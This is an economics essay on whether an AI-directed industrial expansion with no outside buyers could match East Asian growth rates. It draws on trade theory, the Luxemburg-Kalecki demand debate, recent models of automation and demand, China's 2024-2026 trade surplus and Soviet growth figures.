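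The delay is more serious. Between 2000 and 2012 China's steel output grew 15 percent a year, but world steel output grew only 5 percent, because other countries' production barely increased. An expansion at world scale would have to raise the world figure. Weak demand in rich countries held that figure down, so it is not a physical limit. Iron ore exports are a better guide to what miners can do under pressure. They grew about 9 percent a year between 2003 and 2009, at prices that made almost any mine profitable.

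Better planning could raise that rate, because much of the delay came from unexpected demand. An AI that planned the sector's construction could order mines and steelworks together. It would still have to wait for them to be built, and the wait matters more the faster the economy grows. If a mine takes five years to build and demand for ore grows 9 percent a year, miners must always have 54 percent as much capacity under construction as in operation. At 30 percent growth they need 2.7 times as much under construction as in operation, all of it using up machines and steel before it yields any ore. Cutting the building time to two years would reduce that to 0.7 times.

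## Why exporting works for one small economy and not for all at once

Exporting helped an economy like Korea's in four ways. It earned the foreign exchange to buy machines that Korea could not make. It let factories produce more than Koreans alone would have bought. It exposed Korean firms to foreign rivals. It also let the country keep adding machines with a smaller fall in returns than the same investment would have caused in a closed economy.

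The world as a whole has no use for foreign exchange, since it has nobody outside it to pay. It still needs large factories, pressure on firms to cut costs and a good return on new machines, but would have to get them without exporting.

### Scale and competition

A hypothetical car plant costs 100 million dollars a year to keep open, plus 5,000 dollars in labour and materials for each car. If it makes 10,000 cars a year, each costs 15,000 dollars. At 100,000 cars the cost falls to 6,000 dollars, and at a million to 5,100. A country whose people buy 10,000 cars a year can hardly build cars cheaply unless it exports them.

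*Comparative Advantage and Development Policy Twenty Years Later* (Krueger, 1982) considered small home markets and economies of scale among the possible reasons why export-oriented countries performed differently from inward-looking ones. Tong-il, for example, exported more than half of the machining centres it made in 1983, so without foreign buyers it would have spread its fixed costs over fewer than half as many machines.

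Ventura (2005), in *A Global View of Economic Growth*, gives a formula for the disadvantage of being small. A closed economy with λ times another's labour and capital produces λ^µ times as much, where µ measures economies of scale. If µ is 1.1, an illustrative value, a country with 6 percent of its neighbour's labour and capital produces only 4.5 percent as much, so it is about a quarter less productive. Access to a market of the neighbour's size would remove that handicap, adding nearly 1 percentage point a year to growth if the gain were spread over 30 years.

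The world already has this benefit, because its home market includes every buyer. As that market grows, the cost of making an existing product still falls, but by less and less, as in the car plant.

Exporting also subjects firms to competition. Daewoo could not have charged Europeans what it charged Koreans for an excavator. In Ventura's model, free trade shuts down any producer whose costs are above the world's lowest.

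Competition of this kind requires separate firms that can take one another's customers across borders, but it does not require an outside economy, since all the rivals are already part of the world economy. If a single planner ran the whole AI-directed sector, it would need some other way to find out which factories were wasteful.

### How a small economy puts off diminishing returns

In *Growth and Interdependence*, Ventura (1997) set out to explain how a few export-oriented East Asian economies had grown faster than any before them. He started from a standard model in which households choose how much to save, and added a weak form of the factor-price-equalisation theorem. Under this theorem, wages and the return on capital tend to become equal across countries that make the same goods by the same methods and trade them freely, even if no workers or machines cross a border.

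A hypothetical country has 100 workers and two industries. A clothing worker uses one machine and makes goods worth 10 a year. A chemical worker uses four machines and makes goods worth 16. At these prices each worker earns 8 and each machine earns 2, which accounts for the full value of both products (8 + 2 = 10 and 8 + 4 × 2 = 16).

With 160 machines, the country can employ 80 people in clothing and 20 in chemicals. If it saves enough to add 120 machines, it can move 40 people from clothing to chemicals, export the extra chemicals and import the clothing it no longer makes. Each machine still earns 2, because both industries use as many machines per worker as before and the country is too small to change world prices.

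A closed economy has to produce the two goods in roughly the proportions its people want. If they always spend the same share of income on each, employment stays at 80 and 20, and both industries end up with 75 percent more machines per worker.

| | Machines | Clothing workers | Chemical workers | Output | Earnings per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 160 | 80 | 20 | 1,120 | 2.00 |
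| After investing, open economy | 280 | 40 | 60 | 1,360 | 2.00 |
| After investing, closed economy | 280 | 80 | 20 | 1,314 | 1.34 |

Output differs little between the two cases, but the return on a machine is a third lower in the closed economy, so people there have much less reason to keep investing.

The open economy avoids diminishing returns only until all 100 workers are in chemicals, which takes 400 machines. After that, returns diminish again unless the country can enter an industry that uses even more capital. In later work, Ventura also acknowledges that the real world is not so well integrated, since wages differ widely between countries and the return on capital probably does too.

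Korea fits the theory only partly. In Young's figures for the non-farm economy, capital grew 3.3 percentage points a year faster than output while capital's share of income fell slightly, so average earnings per unit of capital must have fallen by more than 3 percent a year.

In the sample economy without productivity growth, output growth slows from 5.4 percent to 4.2 percent after ten years. If trade had its full effect and kept the return on capital constant, growth would slow to about 4.6 percent, a gain of 0.4 points in the tenth year. The gain would be smaller if productivity were growing, because the return on capital would then fall more slowly even without trade.

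In this model, returns to capital still diminish under trade, but they depend on the whole world's capital instead of one country's, so a country can ignore the decline only while it is small. The next table assumes that the world's labour and methods stay the same and that capital receives 40 percent of income.

| Who doubles their capital | Increase in world capital | Fall in the return on capital |
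|---|---|---|
| A country with 1% of the world's capital | 1% | 0.6% |
| A country with 15% | 15% | 8% |
| Every country | 100% | 34% |

A country with 15 percent of world output, about China's share in 2011, already lowers the return on its own investment when it invests fast, though by far less than if the whole world invested equally fast.

In Ventura's later model, one effect could offset diminishing returns for the world as a whole. A larger world market can support more specialised suppliers, which makes production more efficient and raises the return on capital. If this effect were strong enough, growth could continue indefinitely.

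### Why fast growers see their export prices fall

The small economy in Ventura's model can sell any quantity at the world price because its chemicals are the same as everyone else's. Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, examined the opposite case, in which each country makes products that no other country makes. Their basic model rests on these assumptions:

- Capital is the only input, and each unit of it always produces the same amount, so production has no diminishing returns.
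- Each country makes its own set of intermediate goods, and the world trades them freely.
- Firms combine domestic capital with intermediate goods from all countries to make consumption and investment goods, which do not cross borders.
- Countries cannot lend to one another, so each must pay for its imports with exports.
- Countries differ in how many products they make, how patient their savers are and how far their policies discourage investment.

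A fast-growing country's export prices fall because its trade has to balance. Suppose its income grows 5 percent more than the world's. It spends a fixed share of income on imports, so its import bill also grows 5 percent more, and its export earnings must do the same. The country is making more of the same products, and foreigners will buy the extra quantity only at a lower price. If a 1 percent price cut raises the quantity sold by 2.6 percent, export earnings rise by about 1.6 percent. Earning 5 percent more therefore takes a price cut of about 3 percent.

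In symbols, the terms of trade change each year by

−(g − x)/(ε − 1) + the effect of new products,

where g is the growth of the country's income, x is world growth and ε is the percentage increase in sales from a 1 percent price cut. The model requires ε to be greater than 1. Otherwise a price cut would reduce export earnings, and a country could become poorer by producing more, which economists call immiserising growth.

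Lower export prices reduce the return on capital in the exporting country, so its people invest less and its growth gradually slows to the world rate. At that point its terms of trade stop falling. With Acemoglu and Ventura's preferred numbers, a country closes about 1.1 percent of the remaining distance to its long-run relative income each year, so closing half of it takes roughly 60 years. Falling export prices would therefore have done little to halt a 30-year boom.

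The effect is hard to measure. In a simple comparison of the 79 countries in Acemoglu and Ventura's study, covering 1965 to 1985, faster growth did not go with worse terms of trade. But countries grow for different reasons. A country that invents better products gains both income and higher export prices, which can hide the losses of a country that just makes more of the same products.

Acemoglu and Ventura wanted to isolate the growth that came from accumulating capital. A country that is poor for its level of schooling and health tends to accumulate capital quickly, so they used only the part of growth that they could predict from a country's income in 1965, after allowing for schooling, life expectancy and membership of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. In this comparison, when growth was 1 percentage point higher, the terms of trade worsened by 0.6 percentage points. Korea, Taiwan, Thailand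 and the Philippines were among the countries whose terms of trade tended to worsen.

If a country grows at 9 percent a year while the world grows at 4, its terms of trade deteriorate by 0.6 percent for each point of the difference, or 3 percent a year. If exports are 30 percent of GDP, the country loses 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 percent of its income each year, so its purchasing power grows by about 8.1 percent while its output grows by 9. With exports at 5 percent of GDP, roughly Korea's share around 1960, the loss would be 0.15 percent.

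The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.27, so the 95 percent range for the loss in the example runs from 0.1 to 1.7 points a year. Leaving out the oil exporters hardly changes the estimate but makes it statistically insignificant. Income in 1965 may also predict falling export prices for other reasons, for instance if poor countries sold crops and cloth that were becoming cheaper anyway. Acemoglu and Ventura call the evidence preliminary. They also note a possible bias in the other direction, because poor countries that were improving their technology would have had better terms of trade than accumulation alone would give them.

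Like China's higher ore bill, this loss reduces purchasing power and lowers measured growth only by leaving less to invest. After ten years of losing 0.9 percent a year, the example economy's income buys 8.6 percent less than it would have at the old export prices. If investment falls in proportion, growth in the tenth year is at most half a percentage point lower.

### When every country expands together

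In a simple example, one country builds ships, another makes cars, and they trade one ship for a thousand cars. If only the shipbuilder expands, it has to accept fewer cars per ship to sell the extra ships. If both expand by 9 percent, the carmaker wants 9 percent more ships and has 9 percent more cars to trade for them, so trade still balances at a thousand cars per ship.

Acemoglu and Ventura's formula gives the same result. When every country grows at the world rate, g equals x and the loss is zero. Only a country that grows faster than the others loses the 0.9 percent, and the others gain from its cheaper exports. Terms of trade cannot worsen for every country at once, since one country's export price is another's import price. An expansion everywhere at once therefore avoids a loss that Korea suffered.

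In Acemoglu and Ventura's model, the world also has constant returns to capital. Doubling the capital stock in every country doubles world output and leaves the return on capital unchanged. World growth therefore depends on saving, policies and technology, and does not slow as capital accumulates. This is the model's most important result for a world-scale expansion, and it contradicts the 34 percent fall in Ventura's version.

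The disagreement is about production, not trade. In Ventura's model, every industry needs workers, so when the whole world adds machines, each machine has fewer workers to run it. Acemoglu and Ventura assume that capital is the only input. An extended version of their model adds labour, but only to make consumption goods. Machines can still make more machines without people, so returns to capital stay constant.

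Constant returns are thus only an assumption of the model. With today's technology, Ventura's version is more accurate, since factories, mines and building sites all need people. If robots could do that work and were counted as capital in the accounts, the other version would be more accurate.

The result also depends on balanced expansion. If AI-directed factories greatly increased the output of chips and robots while the output of food and housing grew slowly, chips and robots would become cheap relative to food and housing. The AI-directed sector's terms of trade would then worsen, as the fast-growing country's do, even though the world as a whole has no terms of trade.

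### Cline's simulation and the replies to it

In the early 1980s many economists were advising poor countries to export as Hong Kong, Korea, Singapore and Taiwan had done. Cline (1982), in *Can the East Asian model of development be generalized?*, warned of a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what works for one country would work for all at once. He worried more about politics than about prices, since rich countries might block imports that threatened their own industries.

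*The Fallacy of Composition* (Mayer, 2003) describes how Cline tested the idea. Cline calculated how much every developing country would have had to export to match the four economies' ratio of manufactured exports to output, adjusted for the country's size and income. The ratio would have had to rise about twentyfold in some Latin American countries and nearly tenfold elsewhere. Developing countries would then have supplied 61 percent of rich countries' manufactured imports in 1976 instead of 17 percent. Cline assumed that a rich country would protect an industry once imports took more than 15 percent of its home market, a threshold many industries would have passed.

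Ranis and Cline (1985) debated the simulation. Ranis's main point was that countries change industries as they gain capital and skills, moving from shirts to machinery and leaving room for poorer countries. They would therefore enter the same markets at different times, whereas Cline's simulation had them all enter at once.

Oleh Havrylyshyn added in 1990 that exporters also import. During the 1970s, rich countries' sales to developing countries had grown in step with their purchases from them, and the extra income enlarged the market that absorbed the imports. Developing countries could also sell more to one another. These arguments weaken the simulation considerably, because it increased developing countries' exports but left their imports almost unchanged.

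Robert Rowthorn repeated Cline's exercise in 1997 for 53 developing countries, excluding the four East Asian exporters. If the 53 had matched the four's export performance, their manufactured exports to rich countries in 1990 would have tripled. He then assumed that income per person doubled in the developing countries and output rose 40 percent in the rich ones. Under these assumptions, exports grew more than eightfold, and their share of the manufactures used in rich countries rose from 2.1 to 11.9 percent. That average is below Cline's threshold, although some industries would have exceeded it. Rowthorn thought rich countries would accept so much change only if their own economies were growing strongly.

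Will Martin's 1993 model of 13 regions allowed for trade in both directions and distinguished between two causes of export growth. When developing countries exported more because they had lowered trade barriers, the gains were small, and falling export prices sometimes turned them into losses. When they exported more because of investment or better technology, their expansions reinforced one another, since each country also bought more. An AI-directed buildout would also expand through investment or better technology.

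Mayer objects that models like Martin's assume rich countries respond to price just as strongly however much they already import. He adds that the models group very different goods together and ignore the cost of moving workers out of shrinking industries. In his own review, he finds that the danger of many countries exporting at once lies mainly in labour-intensive goods such as clothing, where poor countries compete with one another.

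Later evidence supports this more limited worry. Yang and Vines, also reviewed by Mayer, simulated the world of 1995 as if developing countries had kept their 1975 shares of production and trade. They found that these countries' actual growth had worsened their terms of trade only slightly, not nearly enough to make them poorer. *Competition and the Fallacy of Composition*, a chapter from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, likewise found that prices for developing countries' manufactures were weakening, especially for less skill-intensive goods, but found no clear trend towards immiserising growth.

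Some of the success came at other exporters' expense. *The fallacy of composition and contractionary devaluations* (2007) studied 17 developing countries that exported manufactures between 1983 and 2004. A country grew faster in the short run when its currency became cheaper relative to those of competing developing countries, which cannot happen for all of them at once.

In a 1984 book, Cline put the safe limit on growth in developing countries' manufactured exports at 10 to 15 percent a year, compared with the 25 to 35 percent that Korea and Taiwan had achieved in the 1960s and 1970s. *Exports of Manufactures and Economic Growth* (Cline 2008) found that these exports had since grown by about 10 percent a year. Clothing imports had passed the levels at which he had expected trade protection. His main new concern was the growing trade surpluses of China and some other large economies, matched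 by an American deficit that looked increasingly unsustainable.

Developing countries as a group did not export at Korea's pace, so the aggregate record never tested Cline's original warning. It does show that their exports could grow together at 10 percent a year without markets generally closing to them.

### China's surplus and the barriers against it

China has tested the political limit more severely than any other exporter. Its trade surplus was $992.6 billion in 2024 and about $1.1 trillion in the first 11 months of 2025 (Caixin, *China's Trade Surplus Breaks $1 Trillion for First Time*, 2025). In 2026 the surplus passed $1 trillion within ten months (The Straits Times, *China's trade surplus soars past $1 trillion as AI boom powers exports*, 2026). Exports that October were $412.3 billion, 35.2 percent higher than a year earlier (Hürriyet Daily News, *China says 2026 trade surplus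 surpassed $1 tn in October*, 2026).

Much of the increase came from chips, servers and networking equipment for AI data centres. The AI buildout thus still has an outside economy in the sense that Korea did. Companies building data centres in other countries can order equipment from Chinese factories that also serve many other customers.

The United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to as much as 145 percent in the spring of 2025 and had lowered them to 47.5 percent by December, as Horsley (2025) reported for NPR. Chinese exports to the United States fell 18.9 percent in the first 11 months of that year, but exporters found other customers in Europe, Africa, Latin America and the rest of Asia.

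Pressure then grew in Europe. Lamy, Köhler-Suzuki and do Prado (2026), in a paper for the Jacques Delors Institute, put the European Union's trade deficit with China at 360 billion euros in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Chinese exports to the United States fell another 23 percent from a year earlier, while those to the EU rose 5 percent. Volkswagen, which had opposed EU duties on Chinese cars in 2024, was now asking for duties on plug-in hybrids.

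By July the EU was considering case-by-case tariffs and quotas, according to *EU signals emergency import curbs after dramatic surge in Chinese trade gap* (Bermingham, 2026). In November *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (Euronews, 2026) reported plans for an emergency mechanism to defend the European market. Later that month the EU announced provisional measures against imported hybrid vehicles, starting on 1 December, according to *China urges EU to uphold non-discrimination principle in provisional safeguard measures* (Global Times, 2026).

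These events support Cline's political argument more than they support a limit on total exports. Governments raised barriers when a very large exporter threatened their industries. So far, those barriers have changed where Chinese goods go more than how much China exports.

Chinese trade also supports Havrylyshyn's reply. In the first ten months of 2026, exports rose 17.6 percent in yuan and imports rose 23.6 percent, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026). By these figures, the added imports were worth about nine-tenths of the added exports, and the surplus in yuan grew only about 4 percent. But the extra purchases did not go to the places that Chinese competition hurt most. The EU's exports to China fell 2 percent in the first half of the year, which helps explain why rising Chinese imports did not calm European governments.

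### What a closed world has to replace

A closed world can do without export earnings, and no foreign government can shut it out of a market. But tariffs between its own regions would split its market and bring back the disadvantages of a small one. Such tariffs are a real danger because a rapid buildout would displace workers and firms in some regions sooner than in others, as Chinese exports do now.

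A small country can expand the industries that suit it and buy everything else from abroad. The world as a whole has no outside supplier, so it has to expand mines, power stations, machine builders and chip factories in the proportions in which it uses their products.

An economy with no outside buyers cannot keep up its return on capital by moving into capital-intensive goods, because it would have to sell them at home at falling prices. For that, it needs better methods, gains from specialisation or much more labour, and only robots could provide that much labour within a few years.

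In the sample economy, losing this benefit of trade lowers growth by up to 0.4 percentage points in the tenth year. But a world expanding evenly avoids the fall in export prices, which could reduce a fast-growing country's growth by up to half a point by then. A single country would not experience both effects at full strength, because a country that can sell any quantity at the world price does not have to cut its prices. The two figures are rough and about equal, so the effects of exporting on prices and returns give little reason to expect a world-scale expansion to be slower than Korea's.

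## Whether an expansion with no outside buyers can sell its output

An economy that cannot export must sell all its output at home. If AI-directed factories doubled the world's output while employing fewer people, workers might not earn enough to buy the extra goods. Owners would then stop building factories for lack of customers, even if ore and machines were plentiful. A column on US Senator Bernie Sanders's website raises this worry in its title, *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) reports that the worry had reached investors by February 2026.

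### The dispute between Luxemburg and Tugan-Baranovsky

Marxist economists were arguing before the First World War about whether a growing economy could sell its output without outside buyers. Karl Marx had drawn up a numerical table of an economy that consists only of workers and capitalists. In it, one department makes machines and materials, and the other makes consumer goods. Capitalists invest part of their profits each year, both departments grow, and all the output is sold.

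Rosa Luxemburg, in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), objected that the table does not show whom the growing output is for. Workers can buy only what their wages cover. If capitalists consumed the rest, they would have nothing left to invest. If they invest it, the coal industry expands so that ironworks can supply more machine builders, whose machines make more consumer goods for the additional miners and machine builders. Luxemburg called this a "merry-go-round in thin air". She concluded that capitalists must sell their surplus to buyers outside the capitalist economy, such as peasant farmers and poorer countries, and that capitalism could no longer grow once it had spread over the whole world.

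The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same table. In the passages Luxemburg quotes from his 1901 book, he argues that production creates its own market. Total demand can grow even while consumption falls, if industries expand in the right proportions. Crises happen when some industries expand too far relative to others. A planner who knew what every industry needed, and could move workers and capital freely, would avoid crises however little people consumed.

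### A closed economy that sells everything

A simple example shows what Tugan-Baranovsky meant. A closed economy has 400 machines, of which 80 make new machines and 320 make consumer goods. Each machine produces half a unit a year and never wears out. A new machine counts as one unit, costs the same as a unit of consumer goods, and starts work the year after a firm buys it.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
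|---|---|---|---|
| New machines bought by machine makers | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| New machines bought by consumer-goods makers | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Consumer goods bought by workers | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Consumer goods bought by owners | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Total output, all of it sold | 200 | 220 | 245 |
| Consumption as a share of output | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Wages as a share of output | 60% | 55% | 49% |

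Every sale is somebody's income. In year 3, sales of 245 pay 120 in wages and 125 in profits. Workers spend all their wages, and owners spend 60 on consumer goods and the remaining 65 on all 65 new machines. In *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, Bukharin (1925) similarly answered Luxemburg that production itself raises the incomes of capitalists and workers and so widens the limits of consumption.

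Luxemburg also made a more technical argument, recalculating Marx's table to allow for each worker using more machinery as methods improve. She found unsold consumer goods worth 16, 45 and 88 in the second, third and fourth years, but also an equal shortage of machines and materials in each year. Her calculation therefore shows a mismatch between industries, with no shortfall in total demand.

She thought owners could not correct the mismatch, because the goods they have already made determine what they can invest in, and cloth cannot be turned into a steel mill. That is true of this year's output, but owners who see cloth piling up can put next year's machines into steel production.

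### Kalecki's verdict

The example works only because owners want to buy 65 machines in year 3. Kalecki (1991), in an essay first published in 1967, judged that Tugan-Baranovsky and Luxemburg had both made serious mistakes but had still understood something important about capitalism. Tugan-Baranovsky showed that investment could be large enough for all output to be sold, then assumed that it would be. Luxemburg imagined capitalists deciding together not to invest because they saw no final market. Kalecki replied that capitalists "certainly do not invest as a class", and that if they did, they might invest just as Tugan-Baranovsky described.

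In Kalecki's example, owners invest 7 percent of the value of their capital each year, 3 percent to replace worn-out equipment and 4 percent to expand. Demand and capacity both grow 4 percent a year, so firms sell what they expected to sell and keep investing. If owners become willing to invest only 6 percent, investment falls by a seventh, and the people who make machines lose income and buy less. The decline spreads until profits and wages have both fallen by a seventh relative to capital. Owners then have idle factories, so they no longer want to invest even 6 percent. Growth may not resume, and the economy may settle at a level where firms only replace what wears out.

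If owners in the three-year example ordered 52 machines in year 3 instead of 65, and people kept saving the same share of their income, output would fall from 245 to 196. That is less than in year 1, even though the economy would have 90 more machines. The danger also grows as consumption becomes a smaller share of output. Machine makers buy half of all new machines in year 1 but 69 percent in year 3, so demand for machines depends increasingly on machine makers' own plans to expand.

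Kalecki thought new technology could keep investment going without outside buyers, because an owner who builds now has an advantage over one who built earlier. Steadily improving robots would have this effect. But he saw no reason to expect innovation to produce exactly enough investment to keep all factories busy. Bellofiore (2022), in *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki*, similarly reads Luxemburg as a theorist of too little investment rather than too little consumption.

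If one organisation ran the whole AI-directed sector, it could decide the sector's total investment itself. Kalecki pointed out that planners in a socialist economy choose the level of investment first, then set prices relative to wages so that people can buy all the consumer goods produced. Such a sector could still build the wrong things, but it would not cancel factories out of fear that other owners were cancelling theirs.

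### How much outside buyers added in East Asia

Kalecki also corrected Luxemburg for counting all exports as demand added by outside buyers. Only an excess of exports over imports adds to total demand, because money spent on imports could have gone on home-made goods.

By this measure, outside buyers added nothing to total demand in Korea for most of its boom and little in Japan. Only China had a lasting surplus. Spending inside Korea, much of it on investment, kept total demand high. So the loss of outside buyers would not by itself make a world-scale expansion slower than Korea's.

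A closed world would still have governments, and Kalecki treated their purchases, especially of weapons, as an outside market. He thought they had become the most important outside market of his time. Government purchases add to demand when the government borrows the money or taxes profits, but not when it taxes workers, who then have to cut their own spending by the same amount.

### Hammond's objection and Binder's reply

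Samuel Hammond revived the old argument in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. He argued that if capital owners spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and much of the investment would be wasted, as in China's "ghost cities". But he also accepted the usual Keynesian answer that demand shortfalls are temporary and that central banks and governments can correct them.

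A temporary shortfall occurs when people want to save more than firms want to invest at the current interest rate. The central bank can cut the rate so that firms borrow and build more. The government can also spend the money itself. In the example where owners order only 52 machines, it could tax away the 13 units of profit they would leave idle and order 13 machines for public power stations, which would keep output at 245. A shortfall is permanent only if it persists at every interest rate the central bank can set and the government doesn't fill it.

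Hammond's concession removes most of the objection to sustained growth, but the risk of waste remains. In the three-year example, each new machine still produces half a unit a year, so profits do not collapse as long as owners keep ordering. Profits would collapse if owners built machine factories for orders that never came.

*Short note on the supermultiplier* (2020), which starts from Kalecki's essay, describes a theory in which a shortfall in demand could last. Firms invest only to keep their capacity in line with expected sales. In the long run, the economy grows at the same rate as spending that does not add to capacity, such as government purchases, exports and consumer spending on credit. If that spending grew 3 percent a year in a closed world, output would too, however fast robots could build more robots. This holds only if firms have no other reason to invest, such as undercutting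 a competitor.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. He expects demand to keep up, partly because people still lack so much. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new luxuries such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care.

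At 9 percent growth, output takes 27 years to increase tenfold, about as long as an East Asian boom. If it doubles every year, it takes just over three years. Unmet needs are a good answer to the question of who would buy the output at catch-up rates, but a weaker one at the much faster rates Binder forecasts. Those needs also become demand only if the people who have them have money, and Binder's figure does not show that they would.

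Binder's other argument is about rivalry and does not depend on consumers. Firms compete for market share and states for power, so none can invest much less than the others without falling behind. In Binder's technical post *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, two countries start out equal, but one reinvests all its output and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. One reader of the post asked who would be buying a car every other day. Another answered that arms races and attempts to remake the world for an ideology have no natural limit. The first reader thought these scenarios were too specific to describe how an economy normally develops.

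Rivalry between states is a stronger case than rivalry between firms, because a government that wants more weapons than its neighbour is itself the buyer, as in Kalecki's armaments market. Rivalry between firms can keep investment high for years, and it is doing so now. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, attributes much of the present spending on data centres to a race to be among the first to win customers for AI products. But a firm that builds ahead of its competitors still needs customers eventually. Korea's machinery makers expanded fast in the 1970s, and in 1980 they were using less than half their capacity.

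Neither argument proves that owners would invest enough. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder acknowledges that production methods do not determine how much people save and that there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving. The calculations there assume a planner who directs all investment, so they cannot test whether separate owners would order the machines. In the simulations, the machines serve later consumption, which answers Luxemburg's question about whom they are for. Economies that save 60 to 80 percent of output consume more than low-saving economies within a few years.

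### What happens when wages lose their share

Automation itself could weaken demand. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model a closed economy where workers spend all their wages and capitalists save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Automation raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent. At full employment, output would eventually rise by 10 percent. But if the central bank leaves the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, output ends up about 7 percent below where it started. Output falls because firms automate to cut their own costs, and together they reduce the wages that workers spend on their products.

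The same model produces a boom if the central bank keeps everyone employed. Investment leads the boom, and workers' consumption falls at first but later rises above its starting level. The central bank might have to accept some inflation early on and might later need an interest rate below zero, which it may be unable to set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore also recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour. They chose their numbers for illustration and do not predict a slump, so the model shows that policy matters but not how likely it is to fail.

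Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* considers a much larger shift of income from workers to owners. Total output starts at 100, including 38 of spending that doesn't depend on income. Workers receive 60 percent of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. Then AI cuts the workers' share to 5 percent. Goods become cheaper, but people already have most of what they want, so the spending that doesn't depend on income rises only to 40, and total output falls to 52.

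That version leaves out investment. When Imas includes it, owners have to raise investment from 15 percent of output to more than half to keep output at 100. Imas considers this unrealistic unless profitable projects become much more plentiful. A rapid AI-directed buildout, however, ordinarily requires investment on that scale. The sample economy used for growth accounting had to invest 70 percent of its output to grow 9 percent a year when robots did all the work. The same fall in consumption can cause a slump or free up output for a buildout, depending on whether owners want the machines.

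Imas also doubts that the economy would shrink. Labour's share of income would have to fall very far, people keep finding new things to want, and governments would probably intervene before it did.

Workers may also have more to spend even as their share of income falls. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers labour's share whenever firms can substitute it for labour fairly easily. It lowers the wage only if substitution is easier than existing estimates suggest. Otherwise wages rise, but more slowly than output. Those estimates offer little reassurance about an economy where robots can do every job, because the wage falls in the same model when AI is a perfect substitute for labour.

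*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) presents two trends as warning signs. Labour's share of US income has fallen about 19 percent from its 1960 peak, and the number of times a dollar changes hands each year fell from 2.19 in 1997 to 1.41 in 2025. But US output has grown greatly since 1960, so a slow decline in labour's share does not by itself prevent growth. Money can also circulate more slowly because interest rates are low or because the central bank has created more of it.

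### Who would hold the income

If robots did all the work, all income would go to the owners of machines, land and other scarce resources. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates that an extra dollar of AI profits, once it is reflected in share prices, adds only about 1.6 cents to consumption. The contrast with spending from wages is smaller than it looks, because a dollar of share value earns only 5 cents a year at a 5 percent return, and 1.6 cents is about a third of that.

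Concentrated ownership does not have to stop the expansion. If a few owners consumed little and invested the rest, the economy could sell all its output and grow very fast while most people received almost nothing. Binder compares this outcome to an oil state whose rulers can ignore their citizens because they do not need to tax them. Building more machines or weapons could therefore solve the demand problem but would leave the distribution problem unchanged.

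Giving the public a share of the capital would address both. Imas suggests a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund like Alaska's, which would pay people income from capital as their wages fell. Employment subsidies would help only while firms still hired people.

Concentration could also hurt growth by leaving the economy with too little saving. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which people save part of their wages for later life. When automation lowers wages, saving falls and the capital stock shrinks. Encouraging people to consume more would then make matters worse.

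### How to tell a lack of buyers from a lack of supplies

Growth would slow in either case, but more spending would help only if factories were idle. If they were already running at capacity, it would only raise prices.

| | Too little demand | Too little supply |
|---|---|---|
| Factories and machines | Idle in most industries | Busy wherever goods are scarce |
| Prices | Falling towards or below cost | Rising well above cost |
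| Orders | Unsold goods pile up | Customers wait longer |
| Interest rates | Low, with few firms wanting to borrow | High, with many firms wanting to borrow |
| An extra government order | Idle factories fill it | Another customer has to wait |

Binder expects the early years of a buildout to look like the right-hand column. Investors would bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, physical goods would cost more, and underused factories would raise their output.

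Several of these signs can mislead. AI could lower prices by cutting production costs, so falling prices indicate weak demand only if profit margins and factory use fall as well. Unemployment is also a poor guide, because robots could displace workers while every factory runs at full capacity. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, prices rise in the early years of automation even though firms want fewer workers, because wages are slow to fall and prices have to rise relative to wages.

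The two conditions can also occur together. In 2011 about a fifth of China's steelmaking capacity was idle, yet the price of iron ore peaked because mines could not keep up with demand. More spending on steel would have restarted some idle mills but worsened the ore shortage. The economy needed more mines and fewer steel mills, the kind of disproportion Tugan-Baranovsky blamed for crises.

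## Checking the answer against nearly closed economies: the Soviet Union, Maoist China and the world as a whole

On the estimates so far, losing imported machinery might lower a poor country's growth by 1 or 2 percentage points a year, and each of the other losses would usually lower it by about a point or less. If that is right, a large country that traded very little could still have grown at 5 percent a year or more. The Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao both tried to industrialise largely on their own, so their records are a rough check on this estimate.

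### Soviet growth from 1928 to 1940

Stalin's first five-year plan began in 1928. The Soviet statistical office reported that national income then grew 13.9 percent a year until the German invasion of 1941. Western economists recalculated this figure because it valued new kinds of machine at the high prices of their first years in production. The chapter on Russia in O'Rourke and Williamson (2017), *The Spread of Modern Industry to the Periphery since 1871*, gives 5.8 percent a year for 1928–40, about three-fifths of Korea's rate. In *From realism to utopia*, Khanin uses alternative estimates to show that output fell far short of every important target in the plan's first two years. In earlier work he put growth for 1928–41 at only 2.9 percent a year.

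The range for income per head is narrower. Davies and Harrison put the rise at about 60 percent over the twelve years. *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) puts it at 80 percent. These estimates imply growth of 4 to 5 percent a year.

Industry grew much faster than the rest of the economy. Industrial output rose about 12 percent a year, or 9.8 percent a year per head. Electricity output rose from 5 to 48 billion kilowatt-hours, about 21 percent a year, and machine-tool output rose twentyfold, or 28 percent a year, both from a very low base.

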